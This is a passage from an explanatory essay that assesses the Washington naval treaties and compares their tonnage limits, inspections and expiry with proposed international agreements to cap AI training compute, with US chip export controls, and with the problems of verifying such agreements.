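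After 1930, when limits did apply to these types, the United States stayed well below them, and at the end of 1933 it was still more than 157,000 tons under. In 1936 the US Navy had only three carriers that counted toward its total, and about 55,000 tons of its carrier allowance remained unused. Krepon notes that American plans that year did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942. The limits expired before the United States had built up to them, so they can hardly have kept its fleet small.

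The negotiations may still have discouraged shipbuilding. Hall explains that British and American politicians expected each conference to lower the limits further, which made it seem wasteful to build up to the existing ones. The British Treasury used every approaching conference as an argument against new ships. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found that American voters became so attached to naval reductions that rearmament was politically difficult. As a result, Roosevelt could not credibly threaten Japan with a new naval arms race in 1935.

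Stimson's answer is therefore right about the limits themselves but leaves out the hope of further limits, which gave governments a respectable reason not to spend. Naval Gazing argues that treaty limits also protected the British and American navies from some of the cuts that armies and air forces suffered, because they gave the navies a target to present to their governments. The 1934 American building law, for example, was meant to bring the fleet up to treaty strength.

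One lasting harm to Britain came more directly from the treaty. With almost no battleships to build, firms that made heavy guns and armour closed or merged. Hall writes that by the end of the 1920s Vickers-Armstrong was in effect the only supplier, and that the Admiralty had to help keep its plant and skilled workers together. Beatty had predicted this in 1921. When rearmament began, Britain could not make armour fast enough and ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

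Hall thinks the 1935 agreement with Germany may have helped Britain in 1940. The agreement set a known target for the German fleet, so the Admiralty had less reason to demand more battleships and the government could put more of its money into aircraft. This is speculative, since the Treasury might have refused the battleships anyway.

### Without a treaty

The historian Corelli Barnett gives the harshest verdict on the Washington conference, calling it one of the major catastrophes of English history. He thinks Britain should have renewed its alliance with Japan and built more ships. By contrast, Bruce Berkowitz, in his study of arms control *Calculated Risks*, suggests that the treaty may have been irrelevant because no government would have paid for a naval arms race. Both judgments depend on a guess about what would have happened if the conference had failed.

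Thomas Buckley, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, projects that if all three navies had finished their building programmes, the American, British and Japanese fleets would have stood at 10:11:9 in 1928, instead of the treaty's 10:10:6. On these figures, the treaty greatly restrained Japan. But the projection assumes that Japan could have paid for the whole eight-eight fleet, when the navy was already taking about a third of the national budget. Naval Gazing argues instead that the treaty allowed Japan far more tonnage than it could have afforded in an all-out race. Without the treaty, the result would probably have been somewhere between the two.

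Congress might not have paid for a full naval race either. In 1919 it had rejected President Wilson's plan to double the 1916 programme, and it then slowed work on the ships already under construction. Hoffman concludes that the western navies would have been no bigger without the treaties. This is convincing for the later 1920s but less so for the first few years. Several American ships were well advanced, and scrapping them without getting anything in return would have been hard to defend. Harding had also designed his offer so that he could blame Britain and Japan if they refused it, and then ask Congress for the money.

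The most likely alternative was therefore a slower and smaller battleship race. The United States would probably have finished its most advanced ships, Britain would have built at least its four battlecruisers, and Japan would have completed part of the eight-eight fleet. The Depression would have stopped most battleship building after 1929, as it did cruiser building. With more money spent on battleships, navies would probably have built fewer 10,000-ton cruisers in the 1920s, and large carriers would have come later.

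The limits may have mattered most to the rivalry between Britain and the United States. Hall argues that continued competition would have ended in American superiority whatever Britain did, and would have made an enemy of Britain's largest trading partner and creditor. Barnett's alternative, an alliance with Japan, looks weak because it would have given the Americans a strong motive to keep building, and Britain's own admirals expected to lose that race.

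## The naval precedent in proposals to limit AI

Since 2023, researchers who fear that AI could become too powerful to control have drafted several international agreements to limit it, and some of these drafts cite the Washington treaty. One of them, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A footnote to the draft's article on AI training notes that the 1922 treaty listed by name the ships that navies had to scrap.

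In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a limit on AI training below the level that developers have already reached, and cites the 1922 displacement limits as a precedent. It also proposes that governments declare their AI chips, much as the naval powers declared their capital ships and tonnage.

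Both precedents are real but weaker than they look. The 35,000-ton limit on a single battleship applied only to new ships, so Britain kept the *Hood* at 41,200 tons. The scrapping came from the treaty's lists of named ships. The inventories used each navy's own figures, and the British fleet turned out to be about 8 per cent heavier than its figures when measured by the treaty's definition. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher argues that such examples show governments have done similar things before, but he warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be routine.

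Other writers prefer nuclear comparisons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI can do, as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. But bomb designers can reduce the uranium they need only so far, whereas naval architects kept finding ways to fit more into each ton, and AI researchers are learning much faster than they did how to do more with the same computing power.

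### What the drafts would count

An AI model consists of billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Both drafts measure training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and set the same thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with possible monitoring |
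| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

For the middle band, the If Anyone Builds It draft lets a developer go ahead if the new international agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days. The stricter November version requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and limits developers to techniques on an approved list. Both versions allow exemptions, such as those for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

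The ban would set its limit much further below what already exists than the naval treaty did. The *Hood* was only 18 per cent above the battleship maximum. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, which is more than ten times the proposed limit.

The drafts also need a standard way to count operations, comparable to the treaty's standard displacement, because computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Low-precision operations take fewer resources, and a developer might want to count each as half an operation. The drafts rule this out by using the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

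Older models would keep their status, as older battleships did. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The cap on training them further resembles the treaty's 3,000-ton limit on what navies could add when they rebuilt an old ship.

Neither draft limits the number of training runs, just as the 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. AI companies would have the same reason as the navies to build to the maximum, by training many models just below 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the approval rule is a safeguard that the naval treaty lacked, since navies did not need a foreign inspector's approval to start building a ship.

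### A fixed limit when training gets cheaper

A compute cap would not pause AI on its own, as Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out, because better data and better methods would continue to improve the models below it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, published in 2024, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

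The table applies this to the 10²⁴ threshold. The last column uses sixteen H100s, chips that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The drafts would leave groups of up to sixteen unmonitored, and a group that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

| Years after the cap | A run at 10²⁴ FLOP is as good as an original run of | FLOP needed for the ability first banned | Time on sixteen H100s |
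|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, a developer could reach the originally banned level of ability without even having to report the run. The date depends heavily on how fast the compute needed falls. The same hundredfold fall would take more than six and a half years if the compute needed halved each year, and two years if it fell tenfold each year. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

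Cruiser designers never achieved efficiency gains as large as those in AI training. The lighter hull of the *Brooklyn* class saved 280 tons, less than 3 per cent of the ship's weight. Germany's heavy cruisers, the worst case of cheating, were only about 40 per cent over the limit. If training efficiency triples each year, AI researchers would gain as much lawfully in less than four months. The percentages are not directly comparable, because 40 per cent more compute improves a model only slightly, while a cruiser 40 per cent heavier is a much stronger ship. But the strength of steel soon limited how much weight designers could save. Nobody knows how far the compute needed for AI training can fall, though people learn from far less data than current models need, which suggests that it can fall much further.

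A workable threshold would therefore have to fall regularly. The 1922 treaty required a conference after about eight years, and every power had to agree to any change. Over eight years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to more than 6,500-fold. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a conference at least once a year to reconsider the thresholds. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) also wanted the threshold to keep covering high-risk development as training became more efficient.

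The November 2025 draft allows even faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could keep an outdated threshold in force. The book's draft avoids this with a majority vote in a council of fifteen, but it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to be outvoted on this subject.

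Lowering the threshold would work only for a while, because the threshold would eventually reach ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. It also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning. An international body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest.

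The naval equivalent of restricting AI research would have been a ban on research into welding, lighter boilers and stronger steel, which merchant shipbuilders also wanted. The arithmetic supports the argument that a compute cap alone would lose its effect within years, but research is much harder to observe than a shipyard or a data centre. The draft suggests interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so far more than 5,000 people might make a useful discovery.

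### Chips built to the export limit

The closest modern parallel to the treaty cruiser comes from American limits on chip exports to China. The United States sets these limits alone, not by treaty, and can change them when it likes. But like the tonnage limits, they restrict a proxy for the capability they are meant to control. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors.

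In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded two limits at once. One was processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of binary digits in each number. The other was the speed at which a chip exchanged data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second:

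312 trillion operations × 16 digits = 4,992 (limit 4,800)

Nvidia kept the A100's processor unchanged, slowed its connection to other chips by a third, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did much the same with the newer H100 and called it the H800.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connection, gigabytes per second | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
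| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

In October 2023 the department dropped connection speed from the test and relied on processing performance. It also extended the controls to weaker chips, starting at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance per square millimetre was about 2.9.

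The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, which made it a poor chip for training. But the new rule did not limit memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model, so the H20 was competitive at that task. Navies had done something similar after 1930, when the limit on 8-inch guns led the Americans to put fifteen 6-inch guns on a hull the size of a heavy cruiser's.

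The US government could close these gaps faster than the naval powers did. Small carriers were exempt from the tonnage totals for eight years, while Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips escaped the export rule for one. Even a year mattered, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its later R1 model caused Nvidia's market value to fall by about $589 billion in a day. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, this time because of its memory and connection speeds, then relented that summer. By December politics was changing the limit more than engineering was. That month President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

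A limit on exports alone does not cover chips that a company rents in a data centre abroad. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg want the controls to cover cloud access as well.

### Cheating, inspection and secrets

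Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, reject limits on AI altogether. They think arms control works by counting weapons and capping them, and that this makes no sense for a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find the same equipment in either case. They also expect China to sign an agreement and ignore it, as Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead.

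The naval record supports critics of an AI treaty on enforcement. British officials had the overweight *Gorizia* in a dry dock and made no protest. But the critics' objection to counting applies only partly to the MIRI drafts, which would count training runs and chips and leave most uses of a finished model unrestricted. Their alternative, export controls, also depends on knowing where the chips are, so it is weakened by the same smuggling and cloud access that they offer as proof that a treaty would fail.

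The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also starts from an American lead but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he argues that China has good reason to negotiate now because it is behind and fears an American attack. Kato Tomosaburo reasoned similarly in 1921, when he accepted 60 per cent because Japan would lose an open race. That bargain lasted more than a decade, but it depended on Kato's side staying in charge in Tokyo.

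Even governments that want a limit may be unable to agree on how to check it. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a general reason for this. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection reassures one side but can expose the other to attack. Put simply, an agreement is possible only if:

access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

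Checking battleships' tonnage required much more access than counting them. An inspector who boarded the *Bismarck* to measure its fuel would probably also have learned something about its armour and compartments, information that would have been useful to the Royal Navy in a war.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a Canadian professor, applies the trade-off to AI. He explains that inspectors checking the size of a training run might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, and what they are calculating. Those details could also reveal trade secrets, or which sites do intelligence work. Better AI makes the problem worse because it lets an analyst infer more from the same records. A government that fears this will release less information, and its rival will then demand more access.

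Daley suggests designing the records to confirm compliance and disclose as little else as possible, with a way for the inspected country to check what has left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Some of the remaining doubt would be political. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

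Daley examines a more limited bargain than MIRI's. The United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. This is closer to the 1936 naval treaty, which required advance notice of new ships. Germany's false figures for the *Bismarck* show that a declaration is of little use unless someone can check it.

### Where AI differs from warships

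Scrapping a battleship eliminated it, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. Daley therefore insists that monitors must catch a banned training run while it is under way. Once the model exists and someone has copied it, they can only report what happened. Chips are better suited to a naval-style treaty because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. The November 2025 draft would require an official certificate for each chip destroyed.

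The two cases also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. A heavy cruiser 1,000 tons over the limit did not decide a war. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could lead to human extinction, so their agreement must not fail even once, a standard no naval treaty came near. The naval example is more encouraging if the danger is less absolute and comes from a gradual shift in power between countries.

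Training compute is also only part of what makes an AI capable. A developer can let a finished model use more computing power on each problem, which Daley notes can add abilities without another training run. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have advanced a great deal since. In April 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. A cap on new training would leave such models in service, and companies could spend the money they saved on running them.

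Battleships were easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) finds that arms control becomes harder when a weapon resembles a civilian product, or when the same technology is used throughout much of the economy. For the naval negotiators this was a minor problem, limited to liners that could mount 6-inch guns, but they never solved it. The problem is central to limiting AI, because one data centre can serve hospitals, advertisers and an army.

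AI's civilian uses also change the politics of limiting it. Battleships earned nothing, so finance ministers in 1922 were glad to be rid of them. A cap on AI would reduce companies' revenue and economic growth, so treasuries might well oppose it. Ferguson cites projections of $4 trillion to $9 trillion in capital spending by large technology companies over five years, and a cap would put much of that money at risk.

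The governments that negotiated the 1922 treaty were the only buyers of battleships in their countries. Private yards built many of the ships, but the governments placed the orders and could cancel them. AI companies decide for themselves what to train and when to release it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can alter global security faster than states can design rules. A treaty would need domestic laws to bind them, like the one the United States passed for its chemical industry in 1998. AI companies also have far more money and influence than the shipbuilders who paid William Shearer to lobby at Geneva.

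AI developers can build data centres much faster than navies could build battleships. A battleship took three years or more, so two years' notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty gave the other powers time to react. Finke finds that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months. He recommends four months' notice, so that members could leave in time if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, to allow time to make sure that the departing country could not build a superintelligence. It would be hard for one notice period to protect members both from outsiders and from each other.

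### Whether a pause stores up a surge

Opponents of an AI pause often argue that companies would keep improving their chips and methods during the pause, then use all the improvements at once when it ended. People in the field call this an overhang.

The argument is stronger for chips than for methods. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts four years, and by the end companies own enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers would already have used their better training methods in models below the cap, so those gains would not arrive suddenly. But lifting the cap would allow a thousandfold increase in compute at once. Without the cap, developers would have trained models at the levels in between and could have studied each one before building the next.

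At first glance, naval building seems to have surged when the treaty's limits ended in 1936. The five Washington powers began eight capital ships in the fifteen years of the treaty and sixteen in the next 32 months. Britain had ordered the guns for its new battleships in advance and laid the first two keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. Finke expects AI developers to prepare in the same way if they are confident that a cap will end on a fixed date.

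But most of the surge had other causes. Germany, Italy and Japan were rearming or already at war, and Britain would have built more ships in the late 1930s even without the treaty. The navies also did not catch up, beginning only 24 capital ships between the treaty and the outbreak of war, far fewer than in the ten years before the treaty. The enormous American carrier programme that followed is even weaker evidence, because the United States was by then at war in the Pacific.

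The treaties did affect the timing. The 1922 tables would have spread the new battleships over 1931 to 1942. The 1930 treaty put off the first five years of that schedule for Britain, the United States and Japan, so a backlog had built up by the time the limits ended. Finke envisages raising an AI cap in steps, which would work more like the original tables. With the figures above, three tenfold increases would replace the single thousandfold one.

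A long pause can also reduce what an industry can build, as it did for Britain's gun and armour makers. The same could happen to chip factories if a cap removed much of their market. The November 2025 draft would let factories keep making existing designs so that people could keep using current AI, but each chip would add to the computing power available if the agreement collapsed.
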